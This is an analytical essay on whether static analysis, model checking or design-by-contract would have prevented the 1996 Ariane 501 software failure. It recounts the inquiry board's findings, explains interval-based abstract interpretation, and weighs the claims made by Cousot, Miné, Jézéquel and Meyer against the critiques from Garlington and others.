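# Would formal verification have prevented Ariane 501 and similar integration accidents?

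## What failed on Ariane 501, and what a proof covers

Ariane 5 was a heavy rocket that the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, developed as the successor to Ariane 4. Its first flight, Ariane 501, launched from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The cause was a software fault. A program tried to convert a number that had grown too large to fit in 16 bits, and the error shut down both units that measured the rocket's attitude, or orientation in space.

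The loss soon became a stock example in arguments about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis to show that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property under stated assumptions. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a recent case for the method, still lists the accident among high-stakes failures, though only for historical reasons. Some researchers have held that verification would have caught the fault. Others reply that the mistake lay in what people assumed about the flight, and that nobody had given those assumptions to any tool. To judge a prevention claim, meaning a claim that a method would have stopped an accident had engineers used it, a reader needs to know what went wrong in some detail, and what a proof about a program does and does not establish.

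### The failure

The main source is *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. It focuses on the inertial reference system, or SRI after its French initials. An SRI contains laser gyros, accelerometers and a computer that calculates angles and velocities. It sends these to the rocket's on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the on-board computer could switch over at once if the active unit failed.

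H0 is the command to ignite the main engine, about seven seconds before lift-off. The flight went normally until H0 + 36 seconds. At H0 + 36.7 seconds a program in the back-up SRI tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the maximum such an integer can hold. The program had no protection against the resulting error at that point, and the back-up SRI stopped. About 0.05 seconds later the active SRI stopped for the same reason.

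The on-board computer now had no working unit to switch to. The active SRI was sending it a diagnostic bit pattern, which it used as flight data. This data falsely indicated that the rocket had swung far out of its proper attitude. The computer commanded full deflection of the booster nozzles, and slightly later of the main engine's nozzle, to correct the apparent deviation. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. At about H0 + 39 seconds, aerodynamic loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

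The evidence for this chain of events is strong. Search teams recovered both SRIs from the swamp and savanna east of the pad, and investigators read the details of the failure from the units' memory. Engineers also reproduced the shutdowns by running the SRI software with Ariane 501's actual trajectory.

The overflow occurred in the horizontal bias, BH, an internal value that indicates how precisely the SRI is aligned and grows with the rocket's horizontal velocity. To align itself, an SRI finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This works only while the rocket is standing still at a known place. After lift-off, the procedure treats the rocket's motion as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

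The alignment function was still running because of a feature designed for Ariane 4. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before H0, and at five seconds before H0 the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two points, a new alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control. The feature was used once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need it. The project kept it for commonality, presumably, the Board thought, because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before H0, so alignment would have ended at about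 H0 + 47 seconds, some ten seconds after the overflow.

Ariane 4 could not have produced that overflow because its trajectory kept BH below the limit, with an adequate margin, in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and gained horizontal velocity five times faster.

### The decisions behind it

While designing the SRI software, the engineers examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion might overflow. They protected four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because protection takes processor time and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the SRI's computer. They had also concluded that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners made this decision jointly, at several contractual levels.

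The reasoning was hard to find. According to the Board, the source code contained no reference to a justification, and the volume of other documents unintentionally hid the assumption from outside reviewers. De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, treats this loss of knowledge as a hazard in itself, since the Ariane 4 code had no mechanism for storing, inspecting or checking the assumption, and those who reused the code had nothing to check the new rocket against. De Florio describes the overflowing quantity as horizontal velocity, but the Board more exactly identifies it as BH, a value calculated from that velocity. An engineer who knows how fast the rocket will fly therefore also needs to know the calculation to predict how large BH will become.

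The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. Even more important, in its view, the partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification. The specification also didn't state any limits on the SRI's use that resulted from how it was built. The Board thought that stating those limits would have shown that the unit did not fit the new trajectory.

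A third decision turned the overflow into the loss of the rocket. The specification required the SRI to report any exception on the data bus, store the details and then shut down its processor. This makes sense for random hardware faults, which are unlikely to hit both units at the same moment, but not for a design error, which both units share. An SRI also cannot usefully restart in flight after a shutdown, because recalculating the attitude is too difficult. The supplier had followed its instructions, and an SRI that halted at H0 + 36.7 seconds met its specification.

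Testing could have exposed all this. A bench can't reproduce the rocket's accelerations, but engineers could have fed the SRI simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight while a turntable imitated the rotations. Nobody did. The Board's main explanation was that the specification left out the trajectory data, so tests against it did not have to cover that flight.

The project had another opportunity to find the fault at its simulation facility, where engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight. In a closed loop, the controller and the thing it controls run together, each one's output feeding the other. Much of the real equipment took part, but software modules stood in for the two SRIs. The project had planned to include the real SRIs, with simulated signals in place of their sensors, but dropped the plan in 1992. Its reasons were that the SRIs already counted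 as fully qualified, that the test electronics could not match the precision the navigation software needed, that only a model could simulate failure modes, and that the SRI ran in 1-millisecond cycles while the facility ran in 6-millisecond cycles. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still judged the decision a mistake, because a system test exists to check the whole system for its particular use, and some loss of accuracy would have been acceptable.

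ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the press statement on the findings, repeats the Board's conclusion that the loss of guidance came from "specification and design errors" in the SRI software. ESA promised to switch alignment off after lift-off, to stop the SRI from shutting down its processor on a fault, and to run real trajectories on the SRI's electronics. Any one of these changes would probably have saved the flight, as would protecting the conversion of BH. Because so many changes might have helped, it is easy to claim that a given method would have prevented the accident, and there is reason to ask each time which of the changes the method would have led to.

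### Three methods

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, to learn what the program can do on any run. Many analysers look for run-time errors, which are illegal operations such as an overflow or a read outside the bounds of an array. An analyser is sound if it misses no error of the kind it checks, provided its assumptions hold. A program usually has too many possible runs to list, so a sound analyser reasons about a simpler, larger set that contains them all. Abstract interpretation is the theory of how to do this. Some of the analyser's warnings are then false alarms about runs that can never happen. Many static analysers are not claimed to be sound. A lecture from Brno University of Technology classes some forms of static analysis, together with testing, as "bug hunting" rather than formal verification.

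In model checking, engineers describe a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, write a property in logic, and have a program search every reachable state for a violation. For Ariane, the property might be that the on-board computer always has at least one working SRI. The search would find the accident in a few steps if the modellers had allowed one input to stop both units together, but it would find no violation if they had allowed only random hardware faults that stop one unit at a time.

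A contract specifies in the code what a routine requires of its caller and what it guarantees in return. The routine that converts BH could require a value between −32,768 and 32,767 and guarantee an integer close to the original. Programmers can have the requirement checked while the program runs, or try to prove beforehand that every caller meets it. Either way, the next team can read the limit in the code.

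### What a proof assumes

The results of all these methods depend on some description of the world outside the program. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out this relation in the 1990s, and their paper *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) illustrates it with the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo's requirement, a desired state of affairs in the world, is that nobody enters without paying. The computer that controls the turnstile cannot detect a visitor entering, but it can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the mechanism. A specification describes the machine's behaviour at this interface only.

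Deriving a specification from the requirement takes facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the computer does. Pushes and entries alternate, so nobody enters without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Given these facts, the specification can be a rule about locks, coins and pushes, which is that the computer keeps the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins. If a visitor vaults the barrier, it is no longer true that everyone who enters has pushed it, and the visitor gets in without paying even though the computer has followed its rule.

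In symbols the scheme is W, S ⊢ R. W stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and the sign ⊢ means that what stands on its left entails what stands on its right. A somewhat simplified version for the SRI, leaving hardware faults aside, goes like this:

- W: while alignment runs after lift-off, BH stays within the range of a 16-bit integer.
- S: the SRI computes attitude and velocity from its sensors, and shuts down on any exception.
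- R: the on-board computer receives correct attitude and velocity throughout the flight.

On Ariane 4, W was true, S described the unit, and R followed. On Ariane 5, S stayed the same but W was false. The entailment "if W and S, then R" was still valid, because it does not cover cases where W is false. Even a perfect proof of it would therefore not have shown whether R would hold on flight 501.

The engineers could also have tried to prove R from S alone, assuming nothing about BH. That proof cannot succeed, because S permits a BH that stops both units, but the failed attempt would have shown which assumption was missing. Much of the disagreement over Ariane is about which of these proofs engineers would have attempted. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) holds that verification could have found the problem only if the specification had included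 the new range of values. That is true of a proof that assumes the Ariane 4 range, but an analysis that assumes no range could also have found the problem. Such an analysis is more cautious and therefore raises false alarms.

Van Lamsweerde's later *From Worlds to Machines* distinguishes, within W, domain properties, which hold by natural law, from domain hypotheses, which people expect to hold but which may fail. Its running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the hypothesis that a faster engine means the driver wants to start. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the brake releases when nobody means to drive away, even though the derivation of the specification contains no error. The Ariane engineers treated the limit on BH almost as a domain property, "physically limited" or nearly so, when it was a hypothesis about one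 rocket's trajectory.

The same structure recurs wherever software controls physical equipment. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write it as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is a model of the system, x is the data used to design the system, and Ĝ is a guarantee that analysts have established for m and x. A is an assumption about u, which combines m and x with the real system w in its environment e. The real system has the corresponding property G only if A holds. The survey collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. It found that papers rarely specify assumptions in a precise and testable form, and that they often underspecify those about sensing and perception.

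Better proof tools have not removed the dependence on W. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, a system that proves library code terminates normally, without memory errors, on every input under 64 megabytes. The proof covers only the calls that one test program makes to the library, and it assumes that a formal model of the processor and operating system is faithful to the real ones. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports an exhaustive check of existing code whose verdict also depends on a model of the environment. The researchers had no mechanical way to check that model, so they tied each of its actions to lines of source code and ran the real program to reproduce three of the faults the model predicted.

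People have long disagreed about whether this dependence is a defect. Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1989 that a formal specification could and should separate a program from the world, so that programmers need only satisfy the specification. *Engineering and Software Engineering* argues instead that software and the world it acts on are inseparable. Zave puts this most strongly, saying that where requirements are concerned, the environment "is the only thing". By Dijkstra's division of labour, the SRI's programmers did their job and someone else failed to update the specification. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but the flight depended on W being true, whoever was in charge of W.

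### Five links in a prevention claim

For a method to have prevented an accident, five things must all have happened:

1. Somebody applies the method to the part that contains the fault.
2. The analysis checks a property that the fault violates.
3. The description of the environment is true, or loose enough to include what really happens.
4. The people in charge believe the warning.
5. They make a change that removes the danger, and make it in time.

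The probability that the method would have worked is the product of the probabilities of the links, each conditional on the earlier ones holding. If each of five links had an arbitrarily chosen 90% chance of holding, the method would have had about a 59% chance of working. Showing that a tool can find the faulty line establishes the second link and perhaps the third.

For Ariane 501, none of the conditions under which verification would have prevented the accident can be taken for granted. The project's software qualification covered the program in the on-board computer, but the SRI was qualified as a piece of equipment, so a team asked to verify "the flight software" might never have examined the SRI's code. If they had checked that code against its specification, they would have found that it shut down on an exception, as required. Only a check for overflow, or for the loss of both units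 at once, would have revealed a problem. The specification omitted the trajectory, so the team would have needed another source for an accurate model of the environment. The engineers might not have acted on the finding, since they already knew that BH was at risk and had explained the risk away. The fix also had to be the right one, because the rocket would still have been lost if a routine had caught the overflow and then stopped the processor, as the specification required for every exception.

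## The case for static analysis

Engineers can use static analysis to look for possible overflows without first specifying what the rocket should do, because the programming language already fixes the largest number a 16-bit integer can hold. They also don't need to come up with a flight that would exceed that limit. A sound analyser flags every conversion it can't show to be safe, including those the engineers have already decided not to worry about.

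The case for static analysis starts with the fact that it can check for overflow without using a specification. The project had left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's specification, so any check against that specification would have missed the problem.

### Who makes the claim

*Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, written by Patrick Cousot around 2000, has the boldest wording. Cousot developed abstract interpretation with Radhia Cousot in the 1970s. He describes an analysis of two Ariane 5 programs written in Ada, the flight software (60,000 lines) and the inertial unit's software (30,000 lines). The analyser looked for overflows, array index errors, divisions by zero, uninitialised variables and conflicts over shared data. He writes that it was "able to automatically discover the Ariane 501 flight error".

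Antoine Miné (2013), in *Generic and specific abstract domains for static analysis by abstract interpretation*, makes a similar claim on a lecture slide: "Ariane 5 bug detected by Polyspace Analyzer, late 1990s". He gives no source. Miné (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a master's course in Paris, makes a weaker claim, that the accident "triggered the first large scale static code analysis", and does not say on the slide what the analysis found.

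Cousot and Miné describe a tool that found the fault after the rocket was lost. In *Analyse statique*, David Monniaux, a French researcher in the same field, writes that if effective methods of automatic analysis had existed at the time, perhaps engineers would have used them and avoided the accident. He also notes that a good analysis can be wasted if managers ignore the result, if engineers analyse a different version of the software from the one that runs, or if the system operates in conditions that the analysis did not assume.

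All three men helped build Astrée, an analyser that competes for the same kind of work. They are experts on what such a tool can find, but they also have a stake in the story. The claim is therefore worth checking, first against how the method works and then against the evidence that somebody actually did it.

### Intervals, joins and loops

Monniaux lists four properties that no method of program analysis can combine: it runs without human help, it never gives a false result, it proves every true result, and it handles programs that have no bound on their running time or memory. Abstract interpretation gives up proving every true result, so it sometimes fails to prove that a safe program is safe.

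The simplest version works with intervals. Instead of tracking every value that a variable might take, the analyser keeps the lowest and the highest. Take a program that measures the water flowing into a tank:

```
total := 0
while total < 30000 do
    if valve_open then step := reading from 30 to 50
                  else step := reading from 0 to 20
    total := total + step
done
store total as a 16-bit integer
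```

Suppose that all the numbers are whole and that `total` sits in a larger variable until the last line.

After the `if`, `step` lies in [30, 50] or [0, 20], depending on the branch. The analyser joins these intervals by taking the smaller lower end and the larger upper end, which gives [0, 50]. The result includes values that `step` can never have, such as 25, but it still includes every value that `step` can have.

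To add two intervals, the analyser adds their ends, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. Before the loop, `total` lies in [0, 0]. After one pass it lies in [0, 0] + [0, 50] = [0, 50]. The program may be at the top of the loop before or after that pass, so the analyser joins the two intervals and gets [0, 50]. The next two passes give [0, 100] and [0, 150]. Continuing this way would take about 600 passes, and the analysis would never finish for a loop without a limit.

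**Widening.** The analyser therefore compares one round with the next and pushes any end that is still moving out to infinity. In Miné's notation, where [a, b] is the old interval and [c, d] the new one,

[a, b] ∇ [c, d] = [a if a ≤ c, otherwise −∞ ; b if b ≥ d, otherwise +∞].

For `total`, the lower end has stayed at 0 and the upper end has moved, so the result is [0, +∞). The analyser must check that this guess is stable. The loop test restricts [0, +∞) to [0, 29999]. Adding [0, 50] gives [0, 30049], and joining this with the starting value [0, 0] leaves it unchanged. The result lies inside [0, +∞), so the interval holds for every run, however many passes the loop makes.

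The interval [0, +∞) is correct but useless, since it would produce a warning at the last line. However, the check has just shown that if `total` always lies in [0, +∞) at the top of the loop, it also always lies in [0, 30049], so the analyser can keep the smaller interval. This step is called narrowing. Another round gives [0, 30049] again, so the analyser stops. The loop ends only when `total` is at least 30,000, so `total` lies in [30000, 30049] on exit.

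Both ends of [30000, 30049] lie between −32,768 and 32,767, so the analyser proves, without running the program, that the conversion cannot overflow.

If a bigger pipe lets up to 5,000 litres through in a cycle, the same steps give an exit interval of [30000, 34999], and the analyser warns that the last line may overflow. The program is safe for any step up to 2,768 litres and unsafe beyond that, because 29,999 + 2,768 is exactly 32,767. The arithmetic in the program has not changed, and the old tests would still pass.

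If the analyst copies "0 to 50" from the old tank's documents, the proof will hold for the old tank. Without a stated range, the analyser checks every value that the sensor's data type allows. An unsigned 16-bit reading can be as high as 65,535, so `total` could reach 95,534 and the warning appears. It goes away only if someone enters a narrower range. This is the best argument for using the tool on reused software. Code can pass a review even if its engineer has forgotten an assumption, but the analyser doesn't rely on an assumption unless someone enters it.

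The drawback is false alarms, which even simple control code can cause. Miné's example is a rate limiter, a routine that stops an output from changing too fast. Each cycle it reads a signal between −128 and 128 and moves the output towards it by at most 16. The output always stays between its last value and the signal, so it can never leave that range. Interval analysis can't show this because it treats the signal, the last output and their difference as unrelated numbers. Its bound on the output therefore grows by 16 in each round, to 144, 160 and so on. With widening, the bound goes to infinity.

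The remedy is to track relations between variables as well as their ranges. Polyhedra record linear inequalities such as "the output is at least the signal", the relation the proof needs here. They take much more computation than intervals. According to Miné, the computation grows in proportion to the number of variables for intervals and exponentially for polyhedra. Much of the work on analysers since the 1970s has gone into representations between these two.

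For each operation, an analyser of this kind reports whether an error is certain, possible or impossible, or whether the code is unreachable. In 2000, Cousot estimated that 5 to 10% of cases were left undecided and said that engineers must settle these by other means. He also saw it as a shortcoming that general tools mostly check simple properties, such as the absence of run-time errors. Checking a simple property was enough for the fault on flight 501.

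### From the theory to Ariane's code

Abstract interpretation was two decades old when Ariane 501 flew. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, dates its origin to a 1973 summer school, where Radhia Cousot watched Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants, statements that are true whenever the program reaches a given point. She had the idea of calculating invariants instead, starting with intervals, or ranges of values. Loops made the calculation run forever, and she and Patrick Cousot tried several mathematical tricks before they thought of replacing any bound that kept changing with infinity. They added narrowing later, after noticing that continuing the calculation past a solution improved it. Their 1977 paper set out the theory and has been cited thousands of times. Nicolas Halbwachs then implemented an analysis with polyhedra,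 which Patrick Cousot thinks was certainly the first analyser built on the theory.

Whether static analysis could have prevented the Ariane accident depends partly on when an analyser could first handle tens of thousands of lines of Ada, rather than just textbook programs. The candidate is IABC, an analyser from INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science. Some accounts date it to about 1993, while others say it was commissioned after the accident. Both could be right if researchers had a prototype in the early 1990s and adapted it to Ariane's code after June 1996. That is a guess, but it is consistent with Miné's statement that the accident triggered the first large-scale analysis, and with Monniaux's "if".

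If the later date is right, the claim that static analysis would have saved flight 501 depends on a tool that nobody had yet built. Even if the earlier date is right, the project would have had to try a research prototype on a unit it already regarded as fully qualified. The fair version of the claim is that the tool would have worked if it had been ready, and that it could have been ready sooner.

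Gilles Kahn, a computer scientist at INRIA and a member of the inquiry board, held something like this view. According to Monniaux, he wanted the board's report to attribute the accident to a lack of research, but the request was refused. Some people compared the cost of the explosion with the modest sums France spent on computer science. Monniaux reports this with some sympathy, but the board had found several cheap, ordinary measures that would have exposed the fault without new research.

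The board did ask for something close to what an analyser does. Its fifth recommendation, R5, in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, calls for a review of all flight software, including software embedded in equipment, and has three parts:

- The reviewers should identify all implicit assumptions that the code and its justification documents make about the values of quantities the equipment provides, and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use.
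- They should verify "the range of values taken by any internal or communication variables".
- The project team should propose solutions to potential problems in the on-board computer's software, especially in switching from one computer to the other. External experts should review these and report to the board that qualifies the computer.

R5 names no method, and a team could do all of it by hand, given enough time. Its second part, though, describes what interval analysis computes. For the first part, an analyser can list the conversions that depend on an input, but somebody has to know how the new rocket will change that input. To address this, R10 would include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and R9 would have reviewers examine the substance of arguments instead of just checking that verifications took place.

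Gérard Berry, then director of the applied mathematics centre of the École des mines de Paris, explained the thinking behind R9 at a seminar four months after the accident. CNES, he said in *Logiciels* (1996), had asked for a check of this code to make sure it could not produce run-time errors such as an overflow. The check covered everything except the line at fault.

Berry's account does not quite match the inquiry board's, in which the engineers considered the conversion of BH and decided that it needed no protection. Berry was not on the board and was speaking from its published report, so his version may be a loose retelling of that decision. His general point, that Ariane had methods and no tools, still holds. A person checking a list of conversions can pass over one, for a bad reason or for none, and the paperwork will not show it. An analyser checks every conversion, and anyone who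 dismisses a warning has to do so openly.

### Where the trail ends

Cousot's source for the Ariane analyses is *The Software Reliability Verification Process*, which Lacan, Monfort, Ribal, Deutsch and Gonthier presented at a conference in Athens in May 1998, with Ariane 5 as the example. Alain Deutsch and Georges Gonthier were researchers at INRIA. In 1999 Deutsch and Daniel Pilaud founded PolySpace Technologies to develop and sell analysers for Ada and C.

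These dates help interpret Miné's slide. If the discovery was made during the 1998 work, the analyser was not yet a commercial product, and "Polyspace Analyzer" is probably the later name for a tool that began at INRIA. Cousot doesn't name the analyser. The code must have been a pre-repair version of the inertial unit's 30,000 lines, since the fault was there.

Three other things would decide how much the discovery proves, and neither Cousot nor Miné mentions them:

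- what ranges the analysts entered for the inputs, if they entered any;
- whether the analyser classed the overflow as certain or only as possible;
- how many other warnings came with it.

The input ranges given to the analyser matter most. With Ariane 5's trajectory, the analyser would have confirmed what the inquiry board had already shown by running the software on the flight data. With Ariane 4's trajectory, it could not have found an overflow within the first 40 seconds unless its approximations were too coarse to show the margin. With no ranges at all, it would have raised a warning that was available before the launch, and this case would give real support to the claim that static analysis could have prevented the accident. Cousot's word "automatically" suggests this case but doesn't settle the matter. The only further public evidence is a 1998 paper, whose details later accounts do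 not repeat.

The claim that an analyser flagged the line is credible. Such tools routinely find unprotected conversions from large floating-point numbers to 16 bits, and Deutsch, an author of the paper, was in a position to know. But everyone involved already knew which line had destroyed the rocket. A hidden fault in another unit, found before flight and confirmed afterwards, would have been better evidence for a method meant to prevent accidents.

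Polyspace's later industrial use is better documented. In *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability*, MathWorks, which now owns Polyspace, describes how EADS, then the launcher's prime contractor, applied the tool to 100,000 lines of Ada from its own teams and its subcontractors. EADS made it a final quality check for all Ada software. One EADS engineer singled out errors that lead to "a software halt", the response the SRI's specification had required for every exception. The engineers estimated that an error takes about one hour to repair during development, 10 hours during integration, 100 in final validation and more than 1,000 after deployment.

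This is a customer story on a vendor's website, so its praise counts for little. However, MathWorks does not claim there that its product found the 501 fault, although that would be a very effective advertisement. *Space Software Validation using Abstract Interpretation* (Bouissou, Conquet, Cousot and colleagues, 2009), a study funded by ESA, is better evidence of adoption. It reports that industry had by then used abstract interpretation for several years, especially to validate Ariane 5, but that the tools' limitations had prevented wider deployment.

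*Model Checking Ariane-5 Flight Program* (Bozga, Lesens and Mounier, 2001) covers the software on the on-board computer, which misread the diagnostic pattern, but not the overflow in the SRI. Lesens worked for the launcher's manufacturer, and his later paper, *Using Static Analysis in Space* (2010), describes from a space company's perspective how static analysis fits European software standards and affects development.

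### Astrée and the aircraft

Airbus wanted a sound analyser to prove that no errors were left in its software, which is harder than finding errors because a single false alarm leaves the proof incomplete. Laurent Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE* recounts that the company's engineers had no formal specifications to check against, but thought it worth checking the implicit one, that the program commits no run-time error. They expected little from bug finders because strict production rules already left very few bugs in their software. They needed a tool that handled floating-point numbers correctly, and they could not hire highly trained experts to run it or investigate too many false alarms.

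Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris worked on static analysis with Airbus, PolySpace and others in a European project called Daedalus, from October 2000 to October 2002. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2002) report in *Conception et Implantation d'un Analyseur Statique Spécialisé pour l'Analyse de Code Critique* that the group's preliminary analyser took less than a minute for 10,000 lines and produced no false alarms in the experiment. It was based on interval analysis, with many extensions.

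A general static analyser has to handle any program, and its approximations are too coarse for many of them. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007) refined a general analyser for one family of programs and let users tune it to each member of the family. These programs control machines by reading inputs, computing and writing outputs at every tick of a clock. Focusing on this family allowed the group to add the relations that the code relied on, such as those in digital filters, which plain intervals handle badly. The specialised analyser produced "few or no false alarms" on large programs.

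The finished tool, Astrée, came from a French project that ran from December 2002 to March 2006. *L'Analyseur Statique ASTRÉE* (Cousot, 2006) reports that Astrée analysed the flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes and proved that it contains no run-time errors. The group then extended the tool to the larger A380, and the paper also reports success on that aircraft's electric flight controls. In 2009 a German company, AbsInt, took Astrée over as a commercial product.

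The aircraft results strengthen the case by showing that a sound analyser can check a whole control program of realistic size without overwhelming engineers with warnings. If the report had been clean otherwise, engineers would have found it hard to overlook one unprotected conversion. But the results date from seven years after the accident, and they came from a tool built for one family of C programs, after years of cooperation between its developers and the manufacturer. They show what verification could do for the next generation of software, but they are weak evidence of what it could have done in the early 1990s, when engineers were deciding what to do with an Ada program from Ariane 4.

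Airbus had also built such tools into its normal process by 2020, according to Miné's course. Its engineers used Astrée to check C code for run-time errors, and separate analysers for a program's maximum running time and stack memory use. For small C routines, they used deductive tools to prove behaviour instead of running unit tests. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, let them apply results about the source code to the compiled code. The aviation standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 allow formal methods to replace some tests and reviews, provided the method is sound.

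Astrée and Polyspace are still sold commercially, and the property they check remains attractive. OSS-Verify, the 2026 system that proves library code free of memory errors, also needs no specification of what the code is for. Not every widely used analyser provides the same guarantee. Infer, which Facebook released as open source in 2015, checks small code changes as programmers submit them, and its developers chose speed over soundness because Facebook's engineers preferred it. The argument that an analyser could not have missed the Ariane fault does not apply to such tools.

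## The case for contracts in the code, and its critics

An analyser can list the conversions that might overflow, but somebody still has to specify how large the inputs can get. Supporters of contracts want programmers to write such limits into the code, so that anyone who reuses it later will find them. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) applied this idea to Ariane 501 in *Design by Contract*, a two-page magazine column published six months after the inquiry board reported. Meyer ran the company that sold Eiffel, a programming language with contracts built in, so he had a commercial interest in the argument.

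### A reuse error

Jézéquel and Meyer blame the accident on how the project reused a module from Ariane 4 in a new rocket, with no specification attached to the module of the conditions it needed to work. They reach this diagnosis by ruling out other causes. They don't blame management or the language, because the project had systematic procedures for documentation and validation, and Ada's exception mechanism could have caught the overflow. The engineers' analysis of BH was right for Ariane 4, and they argue that people who have proved that something can't happen are entitled not to check for it. They don't blame testing either, because it can never cover everything.

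Their remedy is a precondition, the contract's demand on the caller, which in Eiffel follows the word `require`:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER is
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

`DOUBLE` is a floating-point type, and `Maximum_bias` is a constant that the programmer has to define. Would this have saved the rocket? Jézéquel and Meyer warn that such after-the-fact conclusions are risky, and then say that "the answer is probably yes". They describe three ways it could have happened:

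- **Documentation.** Eiffel's tools extract the contracts from the code into a summary. A quality assurance team "worth its salt" would have checked every call against every precondition and found the mismatch.
- **Testing.** A compiler option turns contracts into checks that run with the program, so a test might have caught the error.
- **Flight.** The checks can stay on in operation and raise an exception when a condition fails. Jézéquel and Meyer thought the project would probably have switched them off to save processor time.

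Jézéquel and Meyer put most weight on documentation. Tom DeMarco, a well-known writer on software projects, supported them in a letter that they quote in the web version. He thought contracts would almost certainly have caught the problem and that almost no other defence was likely to. He was wrong about other defences. The inquiry board reproduced the failure by running the SRI software on the flight's trajectory, and a closed-loop test with a real SRI could have exposed it before launch.

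### The precondition as printed

The most detailed reply came from Ken Garlington, a Lockheed Martin engineer who had worked on flight-control software since 1984, including that of the F-16 and F-22. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997, revised March 1998) addresses Jézéquel and Meyer's claim that contracts would "probably" have helped. He argues only that this is seriously in doubt, not that contracts could not have helped. He also assumes that the rest of the project stays the same, because their column asked for no other change.

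His first objection is to the precondition. In the web version, which he was reading, the routine takes an `INTEGER`. The fault on flight 501 occurred while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so it would have happened before the program checked the condition. The magazine's version takes a `DOUBLE`, so the objection applies only to the web version.

Both versions lack a lower bound, so a bias of −40,000 would satisfy the condition and still overflow. Garlington adds that BH measures an error and should never be negative, so even a lower limit of −32,768 would let meaningless values through. It isn't clear whether the condition should only prevent overflow or also exclude meaningless values.

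His third objection is about scaling. Airborne systems often map a physical range onto the full range of a 16-bit integer to get the most precision out of it. Garlington gives an example in Ada, with invented numbers, in which a bias between −25 and 25 becomes an integer between −32,768 and 32,767. The formula is

n = 1310.7 × bias − 0.5, rounded to a whole number.

A bias of 20, his imagined maximum for Ariane 4, becomes 26,214. A bias of 25 becomes 32,767, and 26 becomes 34,078, which overflows. `Maximum_bias` should therefore be 25. A programmer who made the obvious choice of 32,767 would have a condition that accepts every dangerous value the rocket could produce.

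These faults can be fixed. BH overflowed at the upper end, so with a floating-point input and the right maximum, the column's condition would have correctly failed on flight 501. The SRI's own programmers knew what scaling they used, if any, and could have worked out the maximum. Garlington's example suggests how they could have done it in Ada, where a programmer can declare a numeric type with a limited range. He quotes Jézéquel as saying that such declarations "are a kind of contract".

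Still, the slips are some evidence that contracts are not easy to write. In a newsgroup post of July 2000, Garlington pointed out that the column was written with exact knowledge of where the fault was, yet its contract missed it. Two days later, in an exchange that Garlington quotes, the Eiffel supporter Joachim Durchholz agreed that he could not write the proper specification without knowledge of the field, whether with contracts or any other method.

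### From a written condition to a warning

Garlington's first draft of the critique lists what would have had to go right for a correct precondition in the SRI's code to work as documentation, starting with someone writing it. He doubts that anyone would have, because the engineers considered an overflow of BH improbable, and programmers mostly write conditions for things they think might happen. This is his weakest point, since the engineers had identified BH as one of seven variables that might overflow and had argued for leaving it unprotected. A team used to writing contracts would already have identified the condition to write.

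He is more convincing about who would have read it. Rules often require quality assurance staff to be independent of the developers, and in his experience this makes them better at spotting broken procedures than technical faults. The problem was also in how the SRI would behave on Ariane 5, not in an internal contradiction they could have found. Another company was responsible for the rocket as a whole, so the supplier may have had nobody who could judge whether the condition would hold.

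Garlington also says that senior system engineers tend to prefer documents in English to source code. Jézéquel replied in August 1997 that these engineers wouldn't need to read the code, because a tool extracts the contract and the team reviews it before considering reuse. His reply addresses the objection about format, but it leaves open whether an engineer at the prime contractor would have asked for the contract of a routine deep inside a unit that another company supplied.

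Contracts also give reviewers more to check. The board wrote that reviews on a programme of this size handle thousands of potential failures, and each added condition makes the list longer. To check the condition on BH, a reviewer has to trace every calculation that feeds into it, because no sensor measures BH directly. Garlington notes that the column contains no data on how accurately people do this by hand. Static analysis complements contracts here, since a contract specifies the limit and interval analysis can trace the calculations.

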